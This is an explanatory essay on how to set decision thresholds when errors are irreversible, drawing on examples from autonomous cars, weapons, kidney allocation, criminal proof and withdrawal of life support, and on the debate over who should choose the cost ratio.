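The premium reverses when the action is easier to undo than the delay. Let w be the harm that remains from a wrongful action after someone has noticed and corrected it. If the truth will soon emerge either way, the choice is between acting and correcting later, at an expected cost of (1 − p)w, and waiting and acting late, at pD. The threshold becomes

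p ≥ w/(w + D)

For the car in the previous section, hitting a pedestrian is 99 times as bad as braking needlessly, so its one-shot threshold is 0.01. Braking becomes the more reversible choice if the car can release the brake almost at once. If doing so avoids nine-tenths of the harm of a needless stop, w is 0.1 and the threshold falls to about 0.001.

This version of the rule also avoids an argument about what counts as irreversible. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction. The rule requires an estimate of how much harm would remain after each mistake, so nobody has to sort actions into reversible and irreversible ones.

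Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, shows that changing one assumption can reverse the choice between acting now and waiting. In his example, a policy costs $2 billion and stops the emission of a pollutant. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, and in ten years that figure will be either $10 or $30, with equal probability. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours adopting the policy at once, with a net benefit of $0.5 billion, but waiting ten years to decide is worth $87 million more. If the pollutant disappears naturally at half the original rate, the damage done by waiting lasts longer, and adopting the policy at once is better by $162 million.

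Greater uncertainty also strengthens the case for waiting. If the future damage is either $0 or $40 instead of $10 or $30, the average is unchanged, but waiting is better than acting now by $506 million, assuming the original rate of decay. Waiting is valuable because it can spare people an action they would have regretted, and the wider range of damage makes that regret greater.

### Two thresholds instead of one

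A system that can pass a case to a person needs two thresholds, one for acting and one for holding back. The statistician C. K. Chow published the best pair for equally bad errors in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, a 2020 paper, states his rule as follows. If an error costs 1 and passing on a case costs c, the system should

- act when p > 1 − c
- hold back when p < c
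- pass the case on when p lies between them

Statisticians call the third option rejection, or abstention. If c is 0.2, the system acts when the probability is above 0.8, holds back when it is below 0.2, and abstains in between. It acts whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96, so the scores need to be accurate only near the two thresholds.

*What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) extends the rule to errors with different losses. In the simplest case, a referral has a loss of R and always leads to the right decision. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − p)W, which is less than R when p > 1 − R/W. Holding back has an expected loss of pM, which is less than R when p < R/M. For the commander, with W = 9, M = 1 and R = 0.1, the system should fire above 0.989, hold back below 0.1 and ask a person in between. The two thresholds get closer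 as R rises, and they meet at the one-shot threshold of 0.9 when R = 0.9. R has to include any harm done while the person decides, so an emergency brake has no useful range in which to ask a person.

Reviewers' time is also limited. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, fix the number of cases that people can review and search for the best pair of thresholds within that budget. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines the true positive rate with the share of positive decisions that are correct. In one set of simulations, with 10,000 cases each, reviewing 20% of cases gave an F1 score of about 0.93, and reviewing more cases improved the score by less and less. On their own software for matching duplicate records, the method gave an F1 score above 0.985 with less than 3% of pairs reviewed. But they had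 no correct answers to compare with, so that figure depends on their assumptions that the software's probabilities were right and that reviewers never make mistakes.

For a weapon, review is most useful at the one-shot threshold, because a perfect review reduces expected loss by the smaller of pM and (1 − p)W, which is greatest there. When W is nine times M, reviewing a case with a probability of 0.85 reduces expected loss by 0.85M, compared with only 0.5M for a case at 0.5. Muric and Minton show that reviewers should see the cases closest to 0.5 if the aim is accuracy, but a team that applied this rule to a weapon would spend its reviewers' time on cases in which the system should hold fire anyway.

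### Testing until the evidence is strong enough

A system can also keep collecting evidence and stop once it is strong enough in either direction. Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis met this problem as wartime analysts for the US government, as Coleman recounts in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, and it led Abraham Wald to develop sequential analysis. The test in Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) keeps a running likelihood ratio, L. For each new observation, it multiplies L by

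P(observation, given that the case calls for action) / P(observation, given that it does not)

The system acts when L reaches an upper limit A, holds back when L falls to a lower limit B, and otherwise looks again. To keep the false positive rate to about α and the rate of missed actions to about β, the limits are

A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α)

Suppose the commander wants a false positive rate of at most 0.1% and will accept missing 5% of targets. Then A is 950 and B is about 0.05. If each drone picture is right 90% of the time, a confirming picture multiplies L by 9 and a contrary one divides it by 9. The commander should fire once confirming pictures outnumber contrary ones by four, and stand down once contrary ones lead by two. A decision takes an average of 4.9 pictures for a genuine target and 2.5 for a harmless vehicle. Because L moves in large steps and overshoots the limits, the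 error rates are lower than the commander asked for, with about 0.015% false positives and 1.2% missed targets. A test with a fixed number of pictures would need nine to match those rates. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average.

The arithmetic assumes that the pictures are independent. If the same mud hides the same marking in all of them, four confirmations provide little more evidence than one. Prevalence also matters. If only one vehicle in 10,000 is a target, four confirming pictures leave the odds that the vehicle is a target at about 2 to 3, so it is more likely to be harmless.

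When each test adds its own loss, the decision-maker can compare the loss from deciding now with the loss from one more test plus the expected loss from making the best decision afterwards. Foo and Chang (2026), in *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction*, applied this reasoning to four sets of old patient records, with the information divided into three stages. They treated a missed case as five times as bad as a false alarm, or ten times for deaths in intensive care. The table shows what the average loss from errors and tests would have been if doctors had stopped at each stage.

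| Condition | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.154 | 0.152 | **0.116** |
| Heart disease | 0.486 | **0.444** | 0.476 |
| Diabetes | **0.446** | 0.447 | 0.478 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.918 | 0.921 | **0.846** |

The heart disease result is the most instructive because third-stage imaging improved the predictions but wasn't worth using. It cut the cost of errors by only 0.008 and added 0.04 in testing costs. The diabetes result is nearly a tie and depends on testing costs that Foo and Chang call illustrative.

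The intensive care result is weak evidence for waiting. The third stage added age and sex, which a hospital knows on admission. The model's probabilities were also far too high. Only 8.6% of the patients died, so never raising the alarm would have produced an average loss of 0.86, less than using the model at either of the first two stages. Giving every patient a probability of 8.6% would have produced a Brier score of about 0.08, while the model's best was 0.18 (lower is better). Much of the apparent gain from waiting may therefore be due to how poor the model's earlier predictions were.

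### Deferral in kidney allocation

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) studies deferral in a setting where failing to act can cause the permanent loss. In the United States, the organisation that recovers a kidney from a dead donor offers it to patients in order of priority. The kidney deteriorates meanwhile, and nearly 30% of those recovered in 2023 never reached a patient. The organisation can skip the queue to place a kidney faster. Skipping it needlessly is unfair to the patients passed over, but keeping to it for too long may waste the kidney.

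The researchers calculated results for cost ratios of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 9. Their main results use 0.5, which treats risking a usable kidney as twice as bad as skipping the queue needlessly. At that ratio, the organisation should skip the queue if the probability that someone in the first 100 places will accept the kidney is below 2/3. The researchers chose 0.5 themselves and suggest that studies of clinicians and the organisations' staff could inform the choice.

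The study used records of 143,821 kidneys from 2016 to 2019 and from 2023 to mid-2025, with 21,574 set aside for testing. Two sets of simple rules sorted the kidneys into groups by features such as the donor's health. Each rule had a 99% confidence interval for the share of kidneys in its group that had an early taker. A set of rules made a recommendation only if the whole interval lay on one side of 2/3. The system deferred if neither set made a recommendation or if the two disagreed, which happened for 6.5% of the kidneys. A more complex algorithm, not a person, decided these cases, so the study cannot show how well people would have handled them.

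The deferred kidneys were hard to judge. The complex algorithm judged 70% of them correctly, compared with 85% of those on which both sets of rules agreed. But it did even worse, at 65% or 66%, on the kidneys for which only one set made a recommendation, and the system had decided those without deferring. When the researchers deferred these as well, the share deferred rose to 20.6% and the average cost fell from 0.143 to 0.135.

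The deferral rule missed these hard cases partly because it relied on a confidence interval, which measures uncertainty about a group's average rather than about the outcome for any one kidney. One rule recommended skipping the queue for a group in which 50% to 66% of kidneys would be accepted early. With more data, the interval would narrow and the system would defer less often, even if each kidney remained just as hard to predict. Chow's rule, by contrast, would keep deferring cases whose probability fell in the middle band, however much data the system had.

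### Whether a death can have infinite cost

Some people object to giving a death any finite weight. If W, the weight of a wrongful action, is infinite, then the threshold W/(W + M) reaches 1, and the system may act only when it is certain. Real-world evidence never gives complete certainty, so giving a wrongful killing infinite weight amounts to banning the system. There may be good reasons for a ban, but it would be clearer to argue for one directly than to set W to infinity. If failing to act is the fatal error and M, its weight, is infinite, the threshold falls to 0, and a car must brake at any hint of an obstacle, even a shadow.

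When either error would cause deaths, the formula gives no answer, because acting and holding back both have an infinite expected cost at every probability between 0 and 1. A ship's crew would get no guidance from it whether they were 99.9% sure that an approaching plane was an airliner or 99.9% sure that it was attacking, although almost anyone could say what they should do in each case.

A defender of the idea might reply that "infinite" only means that deaths come before lesser harms. On this view, the system should minimise expected deaths and consider money or inconvenience only to break ties. The ship's crew could then decide by comparing the number of people on the plane with the number on the ship. The car would also have a usable threshold, once deaths on both sides count. If one needless stop in 100,000 causes a fatal crash, and one missed stop in ten kills a pedestrian, the threshold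 is about 0.0001. This version of the view therefore still uses a finite cost ratio, measured in deaths.

The permanence of death is a reason to make W or M very large. The chance to learn more is a separate reason to wait, and it belongs in D. Someone who inflates W to allow for that chance will set the threshold too high when no more information is coming.

### Errors that the action hides

All these formulas need error rates, and an irreversible action can destroy the evidence of its own errors. Nobody can find out whether a discarded kidney would have worked. Pollack and colleagues' data record whether surgeons accepted each kidney, so a model trained on them learns to predict refusals, including mistaken ones. If an agent deletes the only copy of a file, its owner may never discover what was in it. In the worst case, the action causes the predicted outcome, so a mistaken action looks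 correct. This can happen when doctors withdraw life support from a patient they expect to die.

The effect on a threshold is easy to calculate. Suppose only a share h of wrongful actions ever comes to light, while all missed actions do. Engineers who choose the threshold that minimises recorded harm will in effect use hW instead of W, so they will arrive at

hW/(hW + M)

With a cost ratio of 9, the engineers will set the threshold at 0.82 instead of 0.9 if half of the wrongful actions stay hidden, and at 0.47 if nine-tenths do. At 0.47, the system can act when it is more likely wrong than right, even though the engineers may sincerely believe the ratio is 9.

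Hidden errors also weaken safety tests. If only one error in ten would have been detected, 3,000 harmless cases without a recorded error show only that the error rate is below about 1%, not below 0.1%. If no errors would have been detected, even a long record without errors gives no information about the error rate.

Developers can avoid part of the problem by having a system score cases without acting and then observing what happens. This works only if nobody else takes the irreversible action in the meantime. An agent that deletes files can keep copies for some months and count how often someone asks for one back.

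Where neither is possible, the remaining evidence comes from people who chose differently in similar cases. Pollack and colleagues asked an AI agent to check 113 of their rules against medical research, and it proposed reversing eight. Six of those eight rules concerned kidneys with signs of recent injury, which surgeons had often refused. The agent cited studies in which such kidneys did not necessarily fail sooner than others after transplant. But surgeons had judged the kidneys in those studies worth transplanting, so the ones they refused may have been worse.

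## Arguments about who should set the threshold

Every formula so far needs a cost ratio, which data on error rates cannot supply. Somebody has to judge how bad a wrongful action is compared with a missed one. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether the expert who weighs the evidence should also make that judgement. Criminal courts have long divided the judgement among several people.

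### Whether experts can leave values out

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that experts cannot avoid the judgement ("qua" means "in the role of"). His argument runs as follows:

1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough.
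3. How strong it must be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
4. Scientists, as scientists, therefore make value judgements.

People should demand far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner thought statisticians make the same kind of choice when they pick a significance level, and he quoted a textbook statement that the customary levels have no rigid theoretical justification.

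The third premise is the cost rule in words. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, attacked the first premise. Suppose sample tests make it probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. The same probability may be high enough for the monkey and too low for the child, so no single decision to accept or reject the hypothesis suits both, and applying the stricter standard everywhere would be wrong for the monkey. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should report the probability and let the doctor and the vet decide. This problem arose with the early HIV tests, when clinics diagnosed people using cut-offs that the makers had chosen for screening donated blood.

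Rudner had foreseen this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, and so must have decided that the evidence for that figure is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, but he counted the objection among the weightiest against his view and admitted that such difficulties might be fatal to it. The objection applies in practice to a model's scores. Before developers tell customers that 99% of cases scored 0.99 call for action, they have to decide how many test cases are enough to support the claim, and they should require more for a weapon than for a spam filter.

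In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas finds value judgements even in the raw data. In a study completed in 1978, researchers exposed rats to one of three doses of dioxin, or to none, for two years and then examined slides of their livers. Over the next 14 years, three groups re-read the slides and reached different conclusions about the cancer rates. Anyone who reads a doubtful slide risks either missing a cancer or reporting one that isn't there. Too many missed cancers make dioxin look safer and weaken regulation, while too many false ones lead to needless regulation. An industry-sponsored re-reading in the 1990s made dioxin look safer and helped to weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

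Training data can contain similar judgements. If the people who label road scenes mark doubtful shapes as harmless, the model will learn to give such shapes low scores, and whoever sets the threshold later may never know why.

Douglas also argues that values can determine how much evidence a claim needs but cannot substitute for evidence. A developer who fears wrongful shots may therefore raise a weapon's threshold but may not distort its reported error rates.

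Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with the critics of Rudner's original argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of how they have to communicate. An adviser who must call a risk "low", "medium" or "high" has to decide where each band begins.

### Systems that must ship with a threshold

Jeffrey's division of labour suits a model that only informs people. An engineer can supply a well-calibrated score and let each hospital choose its own threshold. A car that brakes on its own needs a threshold before it leaves the factory, because a score of 0.03 has no effect until a threshold determines whether the car brakes. Jeffrey himself noticed that actions come in fewer degrees than beliefs. Someone who is fairly sure that the ice will hold can bet a modest sum on it, but a skater "cannot arrange to fall in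 only part way".

Even then, the engineer doesn't have to make the choice alone. The engineer could tabulate the system's performance at several cost ratios, as Pollack and colleagues did for kidneys, and someone with the authority to choose could pick a row before release. Jeffrey's reply therefore still works during design, provided someone makes that choice.

Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, argues that values also enter a classifier during training. If a bank considers a bad loan worse than a lost customer, its modeller can give the two errors different weights, which produces a different model. Karaca says the modeller should set these weights to match the users' "inductive risk profile", meaning how much risk of error they can accept. This describes training with unequal weights well, but a modeller can also train a model to estimate probabilities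 and apply the weights only when setting the threshold, so the argument does not show that every classifier has such weights built in.

Karaca partly sides with Jeffrey against Douglas. He says that choosing suitable test data may require judgements about fairness, but that comparing a model's predictions with the labels in those data is purely factual. He is right about the comparison, but the dioxin slides show how much judgement the labels can contain.

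A more serious difficulty is whose costs the modeller counts. The bank's risk profile covers its own losses but not those of an applicant it wrongly refuses. In the German loan example, the bank's own costs (W = 1 and M = 5) gave a threshold of 1/6. If a wrongful refusal also costs the applicant 4, W rises to 5 and the threshold to 1/2 (ignoring any harm that a default does to the borrower). For a car or a weapon, counting only the users' losses would leave out the pedestrian or the bystander, who may lose the most. W and M should include harm to everyone the decision affects, which is a reason not to let users set the ratio alone.

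People also make value judgements when they decide what a test result proves. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a research challenge in which models predicted people's life outcomes poorly. If observers wrongly conclude that such outcomes are unpredictable, governments may forgo useful policies. If observers wrongly conclude that the outcomes are predictable, governments may adopt algorithms that harm the people they should help.

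### Criminal proof as a precedent

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in 1769 that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, then under the cost rule a jury should convict when the probability of guilt is at least 10/11, or about 0.91. *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (Pi, Parisi and Luppi, 2019) cites two other jurists, John Fortescue, who preferred twenty to one, and Matthew Hale, who preferred five to one. Those ratios imply thresholds of about 0.95 and 0.83.

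American courts often quote such ratios but refuse to turn them into a number for jurors, and many discourage or prohibit judges from defining "reasonable doubt" at all. In 1887, an Indiana court upheld a trial judge's refusal to tell the jury the maxim about ten guilty persons. Pi and colleagues find these practices hard to justify. They cite studies in which both laypeople and lawyers understood "reasonable doubt" in very different ways, so one defendant may go to prison on evidence that would free another.

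In US criminal trials, several people share the decision about the standard of proof. The Supreme Court held in *In re Winship* (1970) that the Constitution requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Justice Harlan wrote in that case that the choice of standard should reflect "the comparative social disutility" of the two errors. Legislatures set the punishment, which determines much of the harm of a wrongful conviction. Judges decide what evidence the jury may hear and how to instruct it. Jurors decide whether the evidence against one defendant is strong enough, and because nobody gives them a number, they also choose part of the standard. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe expected lawmakers, not jurors, to use formulas of this kind, and to set a standard for the whole trial system rather than for one case.

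There are several objections to stating a number. The Supreme Court has said that attempts to explain reasonable doubt seldom make it clearer to jurors. A juror who feels 91% sure may be right much less than 91% of the time. Some legal scholars also think the standard expresses what the state owes to anyone it accuses, rather than a balance of harms, so it would stay the same however the harms added up.

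DeKay (1996) raises a statistical objection in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*. A threshold of 0.91 does not ensure that ten guilty people go free for every innocent person convicted. Suppose that, on the evidence, 800 defendants are 95% likely to be guilty and 200 are 10% likely. A calibrated jury would convict the first group, including 40 innocent people, and acquit the second, including 20 guilty ones, making two wrongful convictions for every wrongful acquittal. If instead 200 defendants were 95% likely to be guilty and 800 were 50% likely, the same threshold would produce 10 wrongful convictions and 400 wrongful acquittals.

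DeKay's objection applies fully to machines. A general who orders engineers to allow no more than one wrongful strike for every ten missed targets has not told them how bad a wrongful strike is, and the threshold that meets the order will change with the mix of cases. The objections about jurors' understanding matter less because software has to compare numbers anyway. The moral objection may be a good reason not to let a machine kill at all. But once engineers have built a machine that kills, its code contains a threshold, and refusing to state that threshold only hides it from people who might object.

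### When medical treatment is futile

Doctors call a treatment futile when they think it is not worth giving, because it is too unlikely to help or the resulting life would be too poor. In intensive care, that judgement usually leads to the patient's death. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, ask whether AI could help settle disputes about futility. They think machine learning could improve predictions of survival but could not determine how small a chance is too small, because futility is "a value judgement". They call cut-offs such as a 1% or 0.1% chance of full recovery arbitrary, and point out that a patient who would otherwise certainly die may reasonably want a treatment that almost never works.

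Under the cost rule, the patient and the doctor may agree on p but disagree about W and M. A better prediction can settle a dispute about the chance of recovery, but not about whether that chance is worth three weeks on a ventilator. The article is a philosophical review based on a selective reading of the literature, so it does not show that AI reduces such disputes in practice, but its distinction between the prediction and the cut-off does not depend on showing this.

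Laws also differ on who makes this decision. According to Prince and colleagues, Texas allows a doctor who has consulted an ethics committee to withdraw treatment judged futile. They say that Canada prohibits doctors from withdrawing potentially life-sustaining treatment on their own authority, and that an independent board or the patient's substitute decision-maker makes the final decision. Two patients with the same prognosis could therefore have different outcomes because different people decide.

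### The case for and against each candidate

Whoever sets a threshold should know how the errors arise and what harm they cause, be accountable for the result, have no private interest in it, and have the consent of the people at risk. No candidate meets all of these conditions.

**Engineers** often know best how a system can fail. Douglas gives the example of the first nuclear test, in 1945. Physicists realised beforehand that it might ignite the atmosphere, and Hans Bethe calculated that the probability was infinitesimal. Few people outside Los Alamos could have thought of the danger or ruled it out. Douglas argues from such cases that scientists cannot pass all responsibility for errors to outside overseers, who would not know what to look for. This is a strong argument for making engineers disclose what might go wrong, but a weaker one for letting them set the cost ratio, because an engineer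 can know how a brake fails without knowing how to weigh a pedestrian's life.

It is also hard to hold one engineer responsible. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, point out that an AI agent's actions result from its training data, objectives, design and live inputs, which no single person fully controls. They object to blaming a failure on the system's "autonomy", because people chose its permissions, trained it and authorised its use. Recording the threshold and who set it would make one of those choices traceable.

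**Manufacturers** can collect data from every unit they sell, and they can pay compensation. But they have a conflict of interest, because they have a reason to count their own losses in place of other people's. Drivers complain to the company when their cars brake for nothing, while the pedestrians at risk when a car fails to brake aren't its customers. This could bias the company toward too little braking, although lawsuits and bad publicity after a death could bias it toward too much.

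**Buyers** know how common emergencies are where they work and what happens after an alarm, which a manufacturer may not. *When Not to Automate* (2026), a protocol for deciding which jobs an organisation should leave to people, lets institutions change every threshold and says they must "own and document" them. But the buyer may benefit from an error that harms someone else. Prince and colleagues report that doctors sometimes call a treatment futile when the main reason for stopping it is cost. If a hospital set its futility threshold to free beds, it would be rationing care, but the decision would appear to be medical.

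**Operators** can see details of a case that the sensors missed. However, their standards vary widely, as the Air Force's crack inspections showed, and their own interests can distort their judgement. In a history that Pi and colleagues relate and historians still debate, early English jurors believed that convicting an innocent person would damn their own souls, so they acquitted on any doubt and few trials ended in conviction. Similarly, a soldier who would face trial for shooting a civilian but not for letting an attacker escape has a reason to hold fire, while one who expects to die in the attack has a reason to shoot.

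**Professional bodies** can replace scattered individual habits with one considered standard, but in medicine expertise alone has not produced one. Pauker and Kassirer published a formula for treatment thresholds in 1975, but *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) reports, from a search of later literature, that thresholds in practice have generally not been based on it. Professions may also protect their members. Prince and colleagues recount critics' complaint that hospital ethics committees merely move the decision from one set of doctors to another, often without outside review.

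**Regulators** have a public mandate to decide about risks to people who cannot each give consent, and courts and legislatures can overrule them. But they usually know less about a product than its maker, and they may avoid the hardest choice. For example, the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) expect the Act's technical standards to cover procedures and leave the value judgements to providers, most of whom are allowed to assess their own compliance. Requiring a minimum accuracy alone would not help much. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app that never detected it could be about as accurate as one advertised at 99.8%.

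**Affected people** have the best claim to consent and know how an error would affect their lives. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes that, for each use of a system, they together choose a small set of measures and binding minimum levels that the system must reach before deployment. If one of those levels capped an error rate, their choice would largely determine the decision threshold, as a cap does in the method inspired by Neyman and Pearson.

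This proposal is theoretical, and a vote would not necessarily protect the people most at risk. A majority who benefit from a system could outvote the few it might kill, and civilians near a foreign army's target would have no vote. A patient in a coma needs someone else to speak for them, and Prince and colleagues cite research in which relatives and other surrogates misidentified patients' wishes in a third to a half of cases. Voters also need information. Silk (2021), in *Who Is Accountable for Inductive Risk in AI?*, notes that many companies hide their models' results, so people harmed by a model have to prove it wrong despite evidence of its success.

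The candidates have different enough weaknesses that dividing the work among them, as criminal courts do, seems better than choosing one. A public body could consult the people at risk and then set a cost ratio or a cap on one kind of error. Engineers would measure the error rates, buyers would supply the local prevalence, and operators would report facts that the system had missed. Each could then blame the others for a death, so one named person should approve the final threshold and have the power to keep the system switched off.

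### Whether human approval settles the matter

A common response is that the machine's threshold matters little if a person approves each act, because the person makes the final decision. Approval can prevent wrongful actions only if the person has enough time, independent evidence and a real option to refuse.

The threshold affects how much time a reviewer has for each proposal. In the worked example with 10,000 cases, the middle threshold produces 189 proposals and the lenient one 670. A reviewer with 40 hours could spend almost 13 minutes on each proposal at the middle threshold but less than 4 at the lenient one. Whoever sets the threshold therefore partly determines how careful the reviewer can be. Medsker and Virmani observe that some systems act faster than a person can intervene, which leaves no time for review.

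Reviewers also need evidence beyond the score. If they see only the image that misled the model, it may mislead them too. A reviewer who refuses one proposal in twenty at random blocks 5% of both wrongful and correct actions, so the share of actions that are wrong stays the same. Even an expert may add little. Prince and colleagues suggest that a hospital that relies on medical opinion might give an AI prediction the most weight if it has proved more accurate than doctors' predictions. A doctor's signature would be a weak check on the AI there unless the doctor had information that the model lacked.

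Approval given in advance has a similar problem. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) describes an executive who accepts a risk based on a summary, and an operator who later faces the same risk when the system is in an ambiguous state. The operator can't tell from the approval whether this is the situation the executive had in mind.

A reviewer has a real option to refuse only if they have a workable alternative, the authority to choose it and protection from punishment for choosing it. A weapon that fires unless the reviewer objects within ten seconds will fire if the reviewer hesitates, but one that requires the reviewer's agreement will not. Whoever programmed that default has therefore decided what happens when the reviewer is unsure. Later sections examine how human supervision worked in a fatal test-car crash and in military targeting.

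Even an ideal reviewer can correct only the proposals the system makes. At the middle threshold in the worked example, the system proposes nothing in 60 cases that call for action, so the reviewer never sees them. If the system controls a defibrillator or an emergency brake, people can die in those cases. A second, lower threshold could send some of them to a person if there were time for review, but someone would have to choose that threshold too.

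## Surveys of acceptable error in withdrawing life support

Researchers have asked doctors how often they would accept being wrong when they withdraw life support from someone in a coma. Others have studied how often such decisions may be wrong, so readers can compare the error rate doctors say they would accept with estimates of the actual rate.

### A prediction that can kill

When a person's heart stops, the brain loses its oxygen supply, so a patient whose heart is restarted may not wake. According to *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest* (Rajajee, Muehlschlegel and colleagues, 2023), more than 80% of people revived after a cardiac arrest outside hospital are in a coma an hour later, and about half still are after 72 hours. Some of them will wake and live independently, while others will die whatever the doctors do or survive without regaining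 consciousness.

Doctors use several tests to tell these patients apart. They check whether the pupils react to light, record the brain's electrical activity with an electroencephalogram (EEG), and stimulate a nerve to see whether the signal reaches the surface of the brain. They also scan the brain and measure a substance that damaged nerve cells release into the blood. If the signs are bad, doctors may advise the family to agree to withdraw life support, after which almost all patients die. In the United States, withdrawal of life support is the most common cause of death among people who reach hospital in a coma after a cardiac arrest.

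Here the action is withdrawing life support, so a test's false positive rate is the share of patients capable of recovery for whom it predicts a bad outcome. The opposite error is to keep treating someone who will never recover, and who may live for years in a state they would have hated.

### What doctors say they would accept

Steinberg, Callaway and colleagues (2019), in *Prognostication after cardiac arrest*, surveyed 640 medical staff in several countries, most of them senior doctors at teaching hospitals. For withdrawing treatment from patients who might have recovered, 56% said an acceptable false positive rate was 0.1% or less. Respondents were less strict about continuing treatment in patients with no hope of recovery, for which 59% chose a limit of 1% or less.

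Answers varied with respondents' specialty and experience. Palliative care staff accepted higher error rates for withdrawal than others, and critical care staff accepted higher rates for long-term treatment without hope. Respondents with less than five years' experience wanted lower rates of both errors than those with more than ten. The reasons for these differences can't be determined from the survey. Palliative care staff made up 31% of the sample, so a survey with fewer of them might have found a larger majority for the 0.1% limit. A hospital committee's choice of threshold could depend on its membership in the same way.

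A ratio of error rates doesn't measure how much worse one error is than the other, as DeKay's objection to Blackstone's maxim showed, so the limits of 0.1% and 1% don't imply that doctors consider a wrongful withdrawal ten times as bad as futile treatment. To meet both limits, a test would have to identify 99% of the patients who will not recover while misjudging no more than one in 1,000 of those who will. No current test comes close to that accuracy. In the studies that Rajajee and colleagues reviewed, the nerve-stimulation test identified between 31% and 71% of patients with bad outcomes, with a false positive rate of up to 3%. Steinberg and colleagues acknowledge that the respondents' limits may be lower than current methods can achieve. The respondents were therefore describing a test they would like to have, and their answers don't show how they would trade one error against the other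 with the tests they do have.

The wording of the question also matters. *Prognostication survey*, an online questionnaire whose items match those that Steinberg and colleagues report, describes a previously healthy 50-year-old woman whose family says she would not want long-term life support if she could not wake with good function. A test predicts that she will not wake, the doctor advises withdrawal, and the respondent must give "an acceptable error rate in this scenario". Some respondents may have taken this to mean the false positive rate, and others the chance that this particular woman would have recovered.

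A test's false positive rate differs from the chance that a patient with a bad prediction would have recovered. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients would recover, and a test wrongly predicts a bad outcome for 2 of them while correctly predicting it for 400 of the other 800. The false positive rate is 2 in 200, or 1%, but the chance that a patient with a bad prediction would have recovered is 2 in 402, or about 0.5%. If respondents meant the chance for one patient, a limit of 0.1% means withdrawing treatment only when the doctor is at least 99.9% sure of a bad outcome, which implies that wrongly withdrawing treatment is 999 times as bad as wrongly continuing it.

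Respondents also preferred an accurate test to a quick one. The questionnaire includes a series of choices about waiting, such as whether to spend another 24 hours collecting data that would narrow the chance of a good outcome from "0-1%" to "0-0.5%". These choices resemble the real decision more closely than choosing a single error rate does, because a doctor who is unsure on the third day can usually reassess the patient on the fourth.

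A later survey of Canadian physicians found looser limits, but for a different question: how low a test's false positive rate must be for the test to count as definitive. About half said below 1%, a third below 2.5% and a fifth below 5%. These limits apply to a single test rather than the whole decision, and 79% wanted at least two definitive findings before concluding that a patient's prognosis was poor. The results are weak evidence of what Canadian doctors in general would accept. The survey went out through three societies with almost 2,800 members in total, but only 134 physicians answered any part of it, and 71% of those who gave a location worked in western Canada.

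### Patients, families and the meaning of recovery

Both surveys asked only clinicians, although patients die if the prediction is wrong and families may spend years caring for someone if treatment continues. Rajajee and colleagues' guideline panel, which included a patient representative, agreed that most people would consider a fatal false prediction far worse than a long period of uncertainty. That is plausible, but it is a panel's opinion about what patients want, and the panel didn't say how much worse.

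Patients may also disagree with researchers about what counts as a recovery. Most studies use a five-point scale on which 1 is a good recovery, 2 moderate disability, 3 severe disability, 4 a state of wakefulness without awareness, and 5 death. Rajajee and colleagues count 3 as a poor outcome, which groups conscious people who depend on others with those who died. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, count a 3 at hospital discharge as a good outcome because most patients improve in the following months.

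The choice of definition changes the error rate of every test. If a test predicts a poor outcome and the patient would have ended up at 3, the prediction is correct if 3 is defined as poor, but a fatal mistake if 3 is defined as good. *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest* (Benghanem, Pruvost-Robieux and colleagues, 2026) notes that people's views of acceptable disability vary considerably with their values and beliefs. Whoever defines a poor outcome therefore partly sets the threshold, possibly long before anyone discusses error rates.

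### Stated limits and actual practice

Doctors who say they would accept only one error in 1,000 may act on weaker evidence. Rajajee and colleagues recommend waiting at least 72 hours before predicting the outcome, since many patients wake by then and sedatives need time to wear off. At the Pittsburgh hospital that Elmer and colleagues studied, the median time from cardiac arrest to withdrawal for a poor neurological prognosis was 76 hours, and a quarter of these withdrawals happened within about 37 hours.

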